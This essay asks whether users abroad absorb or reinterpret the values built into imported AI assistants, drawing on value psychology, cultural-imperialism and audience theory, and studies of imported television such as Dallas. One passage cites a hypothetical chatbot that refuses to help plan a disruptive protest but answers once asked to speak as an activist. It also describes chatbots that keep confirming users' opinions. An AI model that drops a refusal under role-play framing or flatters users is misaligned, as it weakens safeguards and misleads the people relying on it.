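# Do users abroad absorb or reinterpret the values built into imported AI assistants?

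## What it would mean for users to absorb an assistant's values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen answer questions, give advice and write text in ordinary language. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading ones, and people use them in nearly every country, so much of the world imports its assistants, as it imported films and television series before them. Their answers carry values as well as facts. When someone asks how to divide an inheritance or whether to leave a marriage, the reply gives some goals more weight than others, and the people who shaped those priorities often live in another country.

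Of two older theories about foreign media, the cultural imperialism thesis predicts that users will take on the exporting country's values, while the idea of an active audience predicts that they will make their own meaning from the output. Choosing between these predictions requires a definition of "taking on" a value, which involves much more than using an assistant that has a slant.

### How an assistant comes to express values

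Every assistant is built on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that this text is mostly English and over-represents certain parts of the world. If the text mentions care homes more often than eldest sons who house their parents, the model's predictions will tend to do the same.

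A model at this stage continues text and does not yet reliably answer questions. Developers change that in a second phase, post-training. They first collect questions paired with good replies and adjust the model to make those replies more probable (fine-tuning). Then they collect pairs of replies to the same question, have people mark the better one, and train the model further to make replies like it more probable. The people who write the example replies influence the model, and the people who mark the better replies may too. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, attribute most of the effect to the example replies. They explain that in the usual collections of ratings, the preferred and rejected replies often take much the same position on contested topics, so training on the ratings shifts the model's position very little.

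This can happen without the developer intending it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, describe how a model's answers can be more skewed than the mix of opinions in its tuning data. If seven in ten example replies match the majority opinion of one group, the model may give that opinion more than seven times in ten.

Some developers also write down the values they want their assistants to have, as Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, does in a long document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes these values and says that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model critiques and revises its own replies against these principles, so human ratings are not the only guide. The sources of the principles matter to users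 abroad. The company's 2023 version drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

The last layer is added after training. Askell and colleagues distinguish users from operators, the businesses and developers who build products on the model. An operator writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually can't see. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its rulebook as a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override plus a larger set of defaults that other instructions can change. A Nigerian bank could therefore tell an American model to treat family obligation with respect, and its customers would get an assistant whose slant differs somewhat from the developer's.

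An assistant "expresses" a value when its answers regularly give weight to that value. Whether software can hold a value the way a person does is a separate question.

### Values, value priorities and attitudes

A value is a broad goal, such as achievement, tradition or care for others, that guides choices across situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the field. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) stresses that people rank their values by importance, and that the ranking matters when an act serves one value at the expense of another. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Values that mainly regulate a person's own interests, such as achievement, power and self-direction, are on one side of the circle, and those that mainly regulate relations with other people, such as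 tradition, conformity and benevolence, are on the other.

A person's value priorities are how they rank their values by importance at a given moment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes this ranking from the underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years. Context can shift the ranking quite easily. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) describes priming, in which something activates an idea without the person noticing and makes a value seem more important for a while. Priming alone is unlikely to change anyone's values for long.

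An attitude is narrower, a view for or against one particular thing, such as a policy or a job offer.

A person's attitudes, short-term priorities and lasting values can change separately. A man who puts his parents' welfare first may oppose emigration until he learns what a nurse's salary in Leeds would pay for at home. He then changes his mind about emigration because he still puts his parents first. An hour's talk about careers may make achievement more important to him for the evening, until a call from his mother reverses the effect. Over ten years, tradition might come to matter much less to him while he continues to oppose care homes, now because of the cost. So a researcher who records a new attitude after a conversation has not recorded new values, and one who records new priorities five minutes afterwards does not know whether they will last the week.

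Two people can also endorse the same value and mean different things by it, a point Steinert takes from the psychologist Gregory Maio. Loyalty to one's parents may mean living with them or paying their bills from another continent.

### The four links

Absorption means that a user's own values move toward those the assistant expresses, and stay there. It needs a chain of four links:

1. The assistant's output leans toward the values of one culture.
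2. Users meet that lean in questions where values matter.
3. They take it up at the time.
4. The change lasts and carries over to other choices.

The claim fails if any link fails. The first fails if the output has no lean, or leans the way the user already does, because there is then nothing to absorb. The second fails for someone who only asks for spreadsheet formulas, however slanted the assistant may be about marriage. The third fails when a user reads the advice and does not change their mind, which is why Rahman and colleagues caution that a lean in the output does not by itself establish that users adopt similar priorities. The fourth fails if the user returns to the old ranking by the next day, or if the change is limited to the topic under discussion.

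Each link needs its own kind of evidence, and plenty of evidence for the first does not make up for missing evidence for the third. Researchers can test the first link without users, by questioning the model. The second requires records of what people really ask. The third requires measurements of users shortly before and after a conversation, and the fourth requires observing users again later, when they make a different decision.

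Showing that users do not absorb an assistant's values would not show that the assistant has no influence on them. A user whose priorities shifted for a single evening might sign a contract that evening, which could have large consequences even if the user's values had not changed.

### A job abroad and duties to parents

Suppose an accountant in Lagos, the eldest of four, has a job offer from a firm in Toronto. Her parents are in their seventies, and her father has begun to need daily help. She asks an American AI assistant whether to put the job before her duties to them.

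The reply makes no recommendation and gives considerations on both sides, but four paragraphs concern her career, her independence and her right to a life of her own, while one concerns her parents, mostly in terms of care agencies and video calls. Rahman and colleagues raise the possibility that a reply can look balanced and still emphasize one side more, using a similar dilemma between a better-paid job in one city and a partner who prefers another. One reply proves little. To establish the first link, a researcher would need to ask the question many times in varied wording and compare the weight the replies give each consideration with the weight people in Lagos give it. The second link holds for this conversation, since the question sets achievement against tradition and care. Whether it holds for her use in general depends on how often she asks such questions.

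Absorption is one of several ways she could respond at the third link. She would come to rank her own achievement above family obligation, as in the reply, and would still do so months later when her brother asks for help with school fees.

She reinterprets the output if she gives it a meaning or use from her own culture without adopting its values. She might read the advice to invest in her career as advice on how an eldest daughter provides, because a salary in Canadian dollars would pay for a live-in nurse. Or she might treat the reply as a list of arguments to prepare for before the family meets to decide.

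In rejection, she understands the advice as written but thinks it is meant for someone with a different kind of family, so she drops it. In backlash, exposure to the foreign source moves her away from its values. She finds the reply so cold that she gives her parents' claim on her more weight than she did before she asked.

Her decision about Toronto cannot tell these apart. She could accept the job because she has absorbed the reply's priorities or because she sees the job as a way to provide, and she could turn it down after any of the four, absorption included, if the salary were poor. A researcher would have to look elsewhere:

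| Response | How she explains the reply | Her value priorities just after | A different family decision, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | It is right that her own life comes first | Achievement and independence gain on tradition and care | The same shift is still there |
| Reinterpretation | The job is how an eldest daughter provides | Little or no movement | She decides as she would have before |
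| Rejection | Advice for another kind of family | Little or no movement | She decides as she would have before |
| Backlash | A picture of what she does not want to become | Tradition and care gain on achievement | Family weighs more than before, if the backlash lasts |

A values questionnaire cannot distinguish users who reinterpret an assistant's values from users who reject them, because neither group's scores change. Only users' own accounts can show the difference. Those accounts are a poor guide to absorption, though. Schwartz notes that people are rarely aware of their values when making everyday decisions, so users may not notice that theirs have changed.

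Months also contain other influences, such as a cousin home from Canada or a new manager. So an experimenter would recruit many people in her position, assign some of them at random to use the assistant, and compute

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

Rahman and colleagues define their effect this way. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, including the effect of answering a values questionnaire twice.

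### The survey, the questionnaire and the effect sizes

Audits of assistants mostly use the World Values Survey (WVS) as their benchmark. The survey has run in waves since 1981, and the eighth began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Interviewers give a standard questionnaire to representative national samples, and the survey covers almost 120 societies, according to the WVS. Several items bear on the accountant's question. *Family policy from a global perspective* quotes one, "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", which respondents answer on a five-point scale of agreement. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which pools the survey with its European counterpart, includes another on whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life.

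To audit an assistant, researchers put such questions to the model and calculate how far its answers differ from those of each country's population. Tao and colleagues use ten questions, including whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in everyday conversation. Despite the survey's name, some of its questions also measure attitudes, as defined above, rather than values. For example, agreeing that adult children owe their parents care is an attitude because it is a view about one particular duty.

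The PVQ-RR, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, comes closer to measuring values themselves. It has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each of 19 values. An example from *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how like them the person is, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and never see the word "values". Some people give high ratings to everything, and a respondent who answers 5 throughout has the same priorities as one who answers 3 throughout. Researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating. As a result, one centred score cannot rise unless another falls. If the accountant's tradition score drops, tradition has become less important relative to her other values, but she may care about it as much as before.

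Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the questionnaire in 49 cultural groups, including samples from Ghana and South Africa but none from Nigeria, so a researcher in Lagos would want to check it there first. They also caution that comparisons of average scores between countries can be biased. Measuring the same people before and after they use the assistant reduces this concern.

Effect sizes make results comparable across studies that use different units. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If assistant users score 0.4 points higher on achievement than a comparison group, and the standard deviation is 0.8 points, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.5 means the average user would score higher than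 about 69 percent of the comparison group, so the two groups would still overlap heavily.

The measure r describes the linear association between two things, such as hours of use and how much people value achievement. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association, and its square gives the share of variation the two have in common. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24, or roughly 6 percent of the variation. An r from a single survey cannot show which influences the other. Heavy use may lead people to value achievement more, or ambitious people may use assistants more.

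## The two theories of imported media and how they apply to assistants

Scholars were debating whether audiences absorb or reinterpret imported media, mostly television and comics, decades before people could use imported AI assistants. Much of the debate conflated two claims: that a few countries supply what the rest of the world watches and reads, and that this material changes people's values. Researchers can establish the first claim from company records and programme schedules. The second requires evidence about audiences, which hardly anyone collected for a long time.

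### Schiller, Boyd-Barrett and Donald Duck

Accounts of cultural imperialism usually start with a 1976 definition by the American communications scholar Herbert Schiller, which Livingston White discusses in *Reconsidering Cultural Imperialism Theory*. Schiller defined it as the sum of the processes that bring a society into the modern world system, which in practice means global capitalism. Outside powers attract, pressure, force and sometimes bribe the society's elite (its "dominating stratum") into shaping local institutions to fit the values and structures of the system's centre. In Schiller's account, they do this mainly through the media, largely commercial broadcasting.

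The elite's role in this is easy to overlook. On Schiller's account, a minister who opens the national broadcaster to advertisers may matter more than any programme it then shows, and the process can be far along before any viewer changes their mind about anything.

In 1977 the British scholar Oliver Boyd-Barrett proposed the narrower idea of media imperialism. A country is subject to it when another country's media interests put substantial pressure on the ownership, structure, distribution or content of its media, and it has no comparable influence in return. The book *Media Imperialism* traces the idea to three situations of the time: British, French and American dominance of the news agencies, Hollywood's hold on the supply of films and television, and the continuing influence of UK media in independent Ireland. The definition doesn't include what audiences believe, so a researcher could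 test for media imperialism without interviewing viewers.

Ariel Dorfman, a novelist and critic, and Armand Mattelart, a professor of communications, studied the content of imported media. They wrote *How to Read Donald Duck* in Chile in 1971, under Salvador Allende's socialist government. After the 1973 coup, the book was publicly burned and both men went into exile. In the Disney comics they found an obsession with money, poor countries full of treasure for the taking, childlike foreigners, and class relations that nobody could imagine changing. They saw the danger as being that the United States "forces us Latin Americans to see ourselves as they see us", as quoted in the encyclopedia *American Foreign Relations*.

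That is a claim about people's minds, and Schiller made one too. In 1976 he asked what national liberation was worth if a country kept "values and aspirations derived from the apparently vanquished dominator".

### The reader's side

Tomlinson (1991), in *Cultural Imperialism*, objected that these critics had overlooked the audience. In a 1979 paper, Schiller covered the media's power over people in just under half a page before returning to corporations and markets. Dorfman and Mattelart analysed the comics at length, but to explain how the values reached Chilean readers, they assumed that people took the comics as instruction. Tomlinson pointed out that a text has no more direct cultural significance than imported blank paper until someone reads it.

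A skilled critic's reading also doesn't establish what ordinary readers see. Tomlinson cites Martin Barker's comparison of four interpretations of Uncle Scrooge, Donald Duck's rich relative. Dorfman and Mattelart thought the lonely miser distracted readers from the real power of the capitalist class. Another critic saw a mockery of the worship of money, a third saw a biting parody of the entrepreneur, and a fourth thought the stories were about the ways people deceive and destroy themselves.

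The media scholar Michael Tracey complained that believers in cultural dominance had "tended to study company reports, rather than the realities of individual lives". Researchers who find that an assistant's survey answers are closer to American than to Nigerian opinion have gone beyond company reports, but like Dorfman and Mattelart, who analysed Disney comics, they have studied the content and not how people respond to it.

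Stuart Hall's model, which first appeared in *Encoding and Decoding in the television discourse* (1973), had already given the audience a role by treating communication as two separate acts. Programme makers encode a meaning using the conventions they know, and viewers decode it using their own, so the two may not match. *Encoding/Decoding* (Hall, 1980) describes three positions a viewer may take, with examples from British pay disputes. A viewer in the dominant position takes a programme about wage restraint as its makers meant it. A viewer in the negotiated position agrees that everyone must accept less pay to bring down inflation, but is still ready to strike for more. A viewer in the oppositional position understands the intended meaning but interprets every mention of the "national interest" as "class interest".

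Hall thought that encoding limits the meanings viewers can take from a message, and that their readings fall into clusters instead of varying at random from one person to the next. He treated the three positions as hypotheses and expected others to test and refine them.

The accountant who interprets career advice as advice on how an eldest daughter provides for her family is doing something between negotiating the message and opposing it. Even if she took the reply exactly as written, that alone would not show that she had absorbed its values, because people often accept a message they already agreed with. Tomlinson makes this point about viewers who told interviewers that the American serial *Dallas* was right about money.

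Audiences may also prefer local programs to imported ones. Straubhaar (2022), in *Beyond media imperialism*, recalls arriving in Rio de Janeiro in early 1976, expecting to write a case study of cultural imperialism. In the first week, a Portuguese teacher at the US consulate told the class to watch a telenovela or two every night, because that was what everybody talked about. On TV Globo, the most popular channel, three of its own telenovelas and a national newscast had replaced American series in prime time.

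In a 1991 article, also called *Beyond media imperialism*, Straubhaar argued that audiences actively look for cultural proximity, meaning media close to their own culture. Under a later version of the argument, which White quotes, people will tend to prefer national programmes if the local economy can support them, as Brazil's could. Far fewer countries can pay to train a leading AI model than can pay for a soap opera, so people who would prefer an assistant closer to their own culture may not have one to choose.

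### Schiller's reply and what survives

Schiller was unimpressed by the research on audiences. White quotes him asking, in 1989, who had ever claimed that a single plot could inject American values into a viewer. In Schiller's view, the values were transferred through deeper meanings that a programme might never state, such as the assumption that a good life involves buying things. In 1991 he added that nobody could measure one programme's effects separately from those of the whole media environment. *Not yet the post-imperialist era* (Schiller, 1991) describes that environment as a package of film, television, music, sport, theme parks and shopping malls that a few very large companies deliver worldwide. Roach (1997), in *Cultural imperialism and resistance in media theory and literary theory*, found that Schiller still defended the thesis, while Mattelart's position had shifted somewhat.

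The reply is strong because it distinguishes interpreting from choosing. Being free to interpret media gives an audience no power over what is on offer. A Chilean child who thinks Uncle Scrooge is a fool has interpreted the comic freely, but still has to choose from the comics that someone else decided to stock.

But if, as this reply holds, the influence is everywhere and need not show up after any particular exposure, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The *Dallas* researchers joked that a determined theorist could treat viewers who envied the rich characters and viewers who pitied them as equally dominated. Tomlinson concluded that audience studies could weaken the stronger versions of the thesis but never refute it. People who know a researcher is listening may be more critical than usual, and no study can sample the whole world.

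Audience reactions also need interpreting. The sociologist Irene Penacchioni once joined a crowd laughing at a Chaplin film in a town square in north-eastern Brazil, and wondered whether they were all laughing at the same thing. On another occasion, a young man watching the news with her laughed at a fatal boat accident. The same caution applies to evidence that supports Schiller. Boyd-Barrett (2019), reviewing a book by Sulehria, reports the argument that audiences in the colonial world often cheered wildly when a white hero killed a brown or black villain. The cheering is a good reason to doubt that audiences always resist, but we still don't know what cheering meant to those audiences or what they believed afterwards.

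The original claim about supply holds with amendments. White cites figures showing that Globo produced 80 percent of its own programming and the Mexican company Televisa 78 percent, so foreign dominance was never universal. The claim about elites and institutions holds up better, and evidence from Brazil supports it. Globo began as a joint venture with the American company Time Life, and it kept the advertising operation and the promotion of consumer goods after American shows had left prime time. The claim that a foreign text simply manipulates its readers does not hold as a general rule. Slow, cumulative change in values remains possible. To test for it, researchers would have to follow people for years, and defenders of the thesis would have to say beforehand which result would prove them wrong.

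### A conversation compared with a broadcast

A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, but an assistant writes a new reply for each user. Critics therefore have no single text to analyse, and often only the user sees the reply. Some consequences of this favour absorption and others favour reinterpretation.

Privacy probably makes absorption more likely. People often watched imported television together, and the researchers who interviewed them regarded talk among viewers as part of how a programme got its meaning. An aunt who scoffs at the hero's divorce, for example, influences how everyone in the room interprets it. The accountant reads the assistant's reply alone, with nobody there to comment. Her question is about her own parents rather than characters in a serial, and she may not have raised it with her family yet. She may discuss the reply with them afterwards, which would give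 them a chance to influence how she interprets it.

An assistant's replies can also seem neutral. Hall noticed that broadcasters may reproduce the dominant view without meaning to, because they follow a professional code of picture quality and good presentation. The code looks technical, but it leaves the underlying assumptions in place. An assistant's even tone and tidy list of considerations could have a similar effect. Viewers can also tell that a serial is imported from its Texan ranch and dubbed voices, while an assistant that writes fluently in the user's own language gives fewer signs of where it comes from. Cultural proximity might then mislead users, because a reply in their own language may still reflect another culture's priorities.

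The greatest difference from television may be that users adopt the assistant's text as their own words. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes a scientist with a half-formed idea who gets several possible wordings from a language model. One of them "clicks", and from then on it shapes how the scientist understands the idea. The same could happen to the accountant's half-formed feelings about Toronto. If she sends her brother a message that the assistant drafted, about needing to put herself first for once, he will argue with it as her opinion, and she may defend it. The paper calls this loss of the source "provenance laundering", in which listeners judge the words by how much they trust the speaker, who may have forgotten where the words came from.

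However, users can adopt a phrase without adopting a value. They also decide what the conversation is about, a kind of control that viewers never had. If the accountant asks how an eldest daughter in Toronto should divide her salary between her parents and her three siblings, she has already assumed that the daughter should share it with them, which settles much of the question of values before the assistant replies.

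The user can also argue with the assistant. Hall's oppositional viewer could reject a programme's message but not change the programme, whereas a user can object that a care agency is not what her family means by care, and the next reply will probably be different. Smaller cues may be enough. Guglielmo, O'Loughlin and Snowball (2026), in *What Is at Stake?*, imagine a chatbot that refuses to help plan a disruptive climate protest but gives an activist's answer when the user asks it to speak as one. To the extent that replies follow such cues, they reflect users' own priorities and leave few foreign values to absorb.

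That extent is limited because people can correct only what they notice, and the model fills in from its defaults whatever a prompt leaves open. Tiredness makes a difference too. Guglielmo and colleagues cite research in which people passed more tasks to AI systems as the working day went on, so the same user may respond to an assistant rather differently in the morning and late at night.

### When the user helps to write the message

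Hall's model has makers at one end and an audience at the other. Guglielmo and colleagues revise it because a person using generative AI both reads the message and helps make it. They call this person a "produser", and their co-encoding/decoding model describes a circuit that begins with the prompt.

In co-encoding, the user's prompt, the system's interpretation of it, the patterns in its training data, and its designers' instructions together produce a reply. The prompt and the reply can each lean, mildly or strongly, toward or against the dominant view in society. That gives four combinations, which Guglielmo and colleagues illustrate with climate politics.

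| Prompt | Reply | Name in the model | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Dominant | Aligned and hegemonic | A user calls activists who block roads terrorists; the chatbot favours law and order but supports a right to protest |
| Dominant | Oppositional | Contested human hegemony | A user wants support for climate denial; the chatbot disputes it |
| Oppositional | Dominant | Contested algorithmic hegemony | A user wants help with a disruptive protest; the chatbot refuses |
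| Oppositional | Oppositional | Aligned counter-hegemonic | A user and a community-run chatbot work out new arguments against climate denial |

They consider oppositional replies rare at present, because large companies own the systems.

Next the user decodes the reply, with eight possible results. If the prompt and reply both express the dominant view, the user may become more settled in it ("hegemonic enclosure"). If the user challenged that view but the reply repeated it, the user may give in ("reinforced human hegemony") or hold out ("resisting the machine"). If the user started from the dominant view and the reply disagreed, the user may begin to doubt the view or abandon it. If the user and chatbot both oppose it, they may arrive at an interpretation that neither started with.

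In the remaining two results, events outside the exchange abruptly turn the user toward or away from the dominant view. In one example, a woman in a strongly patriarchal setting asks a chatbot for help with acts of defiance until the people around her stop her. Guglielmo and colleagues call both results backlash, although neither requires a reaction against a foreign source.

The circuit closes when the user's interpretation affects the next conversation. That interpretation can change what the user knows, how much the user feels able to do, and how entrenched the existing companies and their systems are. A chatbot that keeps confirming someone's opinions, or keeps winning the argument, comes to be seen as a "Genius Peer", friendly and apparently all-knowing, and the user writes the next prompt with that view of it. A chat normally leaves the underlying model unchanged and affects a later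 one only if the developer trains on it, so Guglielmo and colleagues overstate the effect when they add that each prompt automatically trains the machine.

The model also has a gap when applied to users abroad, because it sorts views into dominant and oppositional without specifying in which society they are dominant. Suppose that duty to parents is the ordinary view among the accountant's neighbours, and that personal independence is the ordinary view where the assistant's developers live. If she defends her parents' claim against the reply, she resists the dominant view in the developers' society and upholds the dominant view in her own. If the reply persuades her, a researcher could record that she accepted the dominant view or that she rejected it, depending on which society sets the standard. A study of imported assistants would have to record users' responses against both societies'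 standards.

Guglielmo and colleagues offer a theory but have no data on users. They expect hegemonic enclosure to be the most common result today, and leave testing this to later research. Their categories would be most useful for describing what happens during a conversation.

### Small changes that accumulate

*Technohybridism* examines lasting change, but in the language of communities rather than the values of individuals. Liapis and Panagopoulos divide the process into four steps. A model generates possible wordings, people select among them by their own standards, they use the ones they selected (uptake), and those wordings stay in circulation (persistence). A community's language changes only if people take up some of the generated text and keep using it, however much the models generate.

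Liapis and Panagopoulos give a hypothetical example from schools. Teachers adopt a model's phrases for written feedback, reuse them across classes, and eventually put them into the marking criteria. Students who write differently may then lose marks. This can happen without anyone adopting a new value or even knowing that a machine supplied the phrases.

The people who approve templates are a more ordinary and more plausible version of Schiller's elite. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that schools, courts, journals and public offices can have far more influence than individual users, because what they write into their documents stays there. They also observe that nobody can select a wording the model never proposes, which is Schiller's point about supply. AI developers influence which sentences people choose from while they are still deciding what they think, whereas television distributors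 influenced which programmes people could watch. Because very many people use the same few models, their separate choices can push a language in one direction without coordination.

The yearly change may be too small to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year an assistant's phrases permanently replace 5 percent of the remaining home-grown phrases in a country's family-counselling leaflets. After ten years, about 40 percent of the original phrases would be gone (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A researcher could attribute this to the assistant only after subtracting the changes that fashion, schooling or foreign films would have caused anyway.

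Liapis and Panagopoulos order the existing evidence by level, from vocabulary through set phrases and framing up to concepts. They find substantial evidence about vocabulary, experiments on framing that mostly don't follow users after the session, and nothing yet about concepts. Values, if they belong in this ordering at all, would be near the top, where evidence is lacking.

They also report behaviour that looks more like an active audience. "Delve" became markedly less frequent in scientific abstracts after people publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word. In complaints to a US federal agency, estimated use of AI writing settled at a modestly higher level in areas where people had less education. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that some people use models to write in the official language that institutions expect. Using an assistant's language to pursue one's own complaint is closer to reinterpretation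 than to absorption, even if it helps that language spread.

### Where the predictions differ

The cultural imperialism thesis predicts that assistants will slowly shift users' values in the same direction across many countries at once. The active-audience view predicts that people will keep fitting the output into lives already shaped by other things. Neither Schiller nor Hall wrote about assistants, so the comparison below extends their reasoning.

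| What a researcher could observe | Prediction from cultural imperialism | Prediction from an active audience |
|---|---|---|
| Values after years of use | They move toward those the assistant expresses, more so among heavy users | They change about as much as those of similar people who do not use it |
| Users of one assistant in several countries | They become more alike | They interpret similar replies differently, in patterns that follow culture and class |
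| Explanations of a reply | Users repeat its priorities as common sense | Users justify it, or dismiss it, with reasons from home |
| Later writing without the assistant | Its framings return along with its priorities | Its phrases may return, but they serve local priorities |
| A local rival of similar quality | It copies the imported product's structure and many of its values | Users prefer it if it feels closer to their own culture |

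Some of these predictions are stronger tests than others. A shift in users' priorities an hour after using an assistant would be evidence against the view that users always filter what they read, but it would not establish Schiller's thesis, which requires the shift to last. Finding no shift after an hour would be only weak evidence against his thesis, since he never expected one exposure to be enough. Much stronger evidence against it would be a study that randomly assigned people to use an assistant heavily for several years and found no movement toward the assistant's values.

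The two theories barely conflict over institutions. Hall's three positions describe how the accountant might interpret a reply, but they hardly apply to her bank, her old university or the ministry that decides which assistant its civil servants use. Schiller's account predicts that such institutions will adopt the imported system early and adjust their own procedures to it. That could happen even while she, and most people like her, kept interpreting the replies in their own way.

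## What studies of imported television and radio found

In the 1980s, researchers began to fill more of the gap in evidence about audiences in the debate over imported media. Some recorded groups of friends talking about an American serial. Others surveyed heavy and light viewers, ran experiments, or compared villages with and without access to a channel. Their results seem to conflict. Different groups interpreted the same episode differently, and foreign television had very weak effects on average. Yet attitudes changed greatly in some Indian villages after cable television arrived, and Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme nationalists.

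### Five communities watch *Dallas*

American exporters sold *Dallas*, a serial about a Texan oil family, to about ninety countries. In *Once Upon a Time, in Dallas*, Katz and Liebes (1984) used the serial to examine three assumptions behind the charge of cultural imperialism: that the programme contains an American message, that viewers notice it, and that viewers in different cultures interpret it the same way.

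Katz and Liebes asked a couple in each group to invite two other couples, all friends, to watch an episode in a living room, and then recorded about an hour of discussion. There were roughly fifty groups, ten from each of five communities: Israeli Arabs, recent immigrants to Israel from Russia, immigrants from Morocco and their children, members of kibbutzim (collective settlements), and Americans in Los Angeles for comparison. Most participants were lower-middle class and had at most finished high school. Katz and Liebes wanted to hear what people said among friends, even if they might not say it alone, because people usually watched the serial with others and talked about it afterwards.

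In the episode, Sue Ellen has left her husband JR, taken their baby, and moved in with a former lover and his father. One Arab group agreed that she had gone home to her own father. Katz and Liebes suggest that the group had fitted the plot to a pattern familiar from their own culture.

*Culture and Narrative Style*, a summary of a later article by Liebes, describes how the groups retold the episode for an imagined friend who had missed it. The Arab and Moroccan groups told the events in order and presented the outcome as almost inevitable. The American and kibbutz groups usually discussed the problems and motives of one character, most often Pam. The Russian groups skipped the story and explained its message, which they took to be capitalist propaganda.

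The groups also differed in how they connected the serial with their own lives. Liebes and Katz (1986), in *Patterns of Involvement in Television Fiction*, counted about 18 statements per group that treated the story as real life and 6 that treated it as something a television company had made. The Russians, Americans and kibbutz members made relatively more statements of the second kind than the Arabs and Moroccans, even among people with the same education. Americans and kibbutz members joked and tried on roles, while Arab viewers were more likely to speak as "we" and to pass judgement. One Arab woman pitied Sue Ellen, but also said that Arab norms forbid her to drink or smoke.

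The cultural researcher Ien Ang studied Dutch viewers, who responded in yet another way. She thought they treated the serial's exaggerated emotions as a kind of play, and that its unhappy turns reminded them how easily people lose what makes them happy.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that one American message reached everyone intact. American programs also didn't always find an audience abroad. Katz, Liebes and Berko (1992) note in *On Commuting Between Television Fiction and Real Life* that *Dallas* failed in Japan.

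### Why a different reading does not rule out influence

Liebes and Katz say they studied how effects might come about, not the effects themselves. They did not measure anyone's values before the serial arrived or years later, so they could not have detected a change.

Groups can interpret a programme differently even as their values shift in the same direction. As an invented example, suppose one community rates the importance of wealth at 2 on a six-point scale and another rates it at 4, and ten years of glossy serials raise both ratings by half a point. The communities are still two points apart and will probably still retell an episode in their own ways. An interviewer who hears those retellings will notice the difference between the communities but not the shift they share.

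The answers also depended on how the question came up. When the interviewer asked directly about the message of *Dallas*, viewers mostly said that the rich, or the Americans, were unhappy or immoral, and implied that they themselves were better off. The Arab and Moroccan groups gave the most moralistic answers. Yet Liebes and Katz report that in more spontaneous talk, the same groups took a different lesson from the serial, that immorality pays and people have little choice but to act that way. An interviewer who asked only the direct question would have recorded only the rejection.

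Katz and colleagues found that many viewers disliked JR but admitted that they wanted to be like him. In one Los Angeles group, a man called Greg praised Bobby's concern for his wife and said he would do the same. Fifteen minutes later, he said he admired JR more, for his ruthlessness, and called Bobby a dummy.

It is unclear which groups were easier to influence. Liebes and Katz first propose that Arab and Moroccan viewers were more vulnerable, because they treated the story as real and lacked the Western habit of discounting television. They then argue the opposite, that moral outrage may have protected the Arab viewers, while the joking Americans had no moral objection ready and might slowly get used to whatever the next serial showed them. They leave the question open because they had only assumed that involvement makes people easier to influence.

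The discussions are good evidence of reinterpretation and rejection, which a values questionnaire could not have distinguished from each other, but they are not evidence that absorption was absent.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

From the late 1960s, delegates at the United Nations argued over satellites that could beam television directly into homes in other countries, and many feared the broadcasts would harm their cultures. In *Analyzing the International Direct Broadcast Satellites Debate*, Elasmar (1993) reviewed the research to see whether it supported those fears, including studies of Koreans who watched the American armed forces' channel, Algonkian communities in central Canada, and people in Belize who wanted to emigrate. Elasmar judged the studies too few, and too varied in method, to support a solid conclusion.

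In 1994, Ware and Dupagne published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, of American programmes and foreign audiences. They found a small relationship. A later meta-analysis of all cross-border television found very weak effects on viewers. It also raised the possibility that the programmes did not cause even these, because something else about the viewers may have led them to seek out foreign programmes.

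This rival explanation, self-selection, is hard to rule out in a survey of 508 Greek high-school students. *Traditional Family Relationships and Television Viewing in Greece* compared students who gave a large share of their viewing time to American programmes with those who gave a small share. The first group were less in favour of having grandparents live with the family, disagreed more strongly that young people should obey their parents, and went to church less often. The two groups did not differ on divorce, on talking to parents about problems, or on the importance of *philotimo*, a Greek value that combines pride and honour.

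The differences were small. Converted to r from the published test statistics, they were about 0.09 for grandparents, 0.12 for obedience and 0.17 for churchgoing. The survey included more than a dozen comparisons, so the weakest of these could easily be due to chance. The favourite programme was *Beverly Hills, 90210*, and sixteen-year-olds who already found church dull and grandparents strict might well have preferred it to the alternatives. The survey could not show whether American television had changed the students' views or students who already held such views had chosen American television.

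Self-selection alone can produce correlations of this size. Suppose that impatience with family rules correlates at 0.33 both with watching American programmes and with not wanting grandparents in the house. If nothing else connects the viewing to the attitude, they will correlate with each other at about 0.11 (0.33 × 0.33), even though the programmes have no effect.

That is close to the average for cultivation research, the tradition the Greek survey belongs to. Researchers in this tradition study whether people who watch a lot of television see the world more as television portrays it. A meta-analysis of 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples found an overall r of 0.107, which means that viewing and beliefs share about 1 percent of their variation. The figure has stayed much the same over the decades, although television has changed enormously. It is larger in small samples, which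 is a reason for some caution. The research covers television in general, not just imported programmes, and it mostly concerns people's picture of social reality, which can change while their values stay the same.

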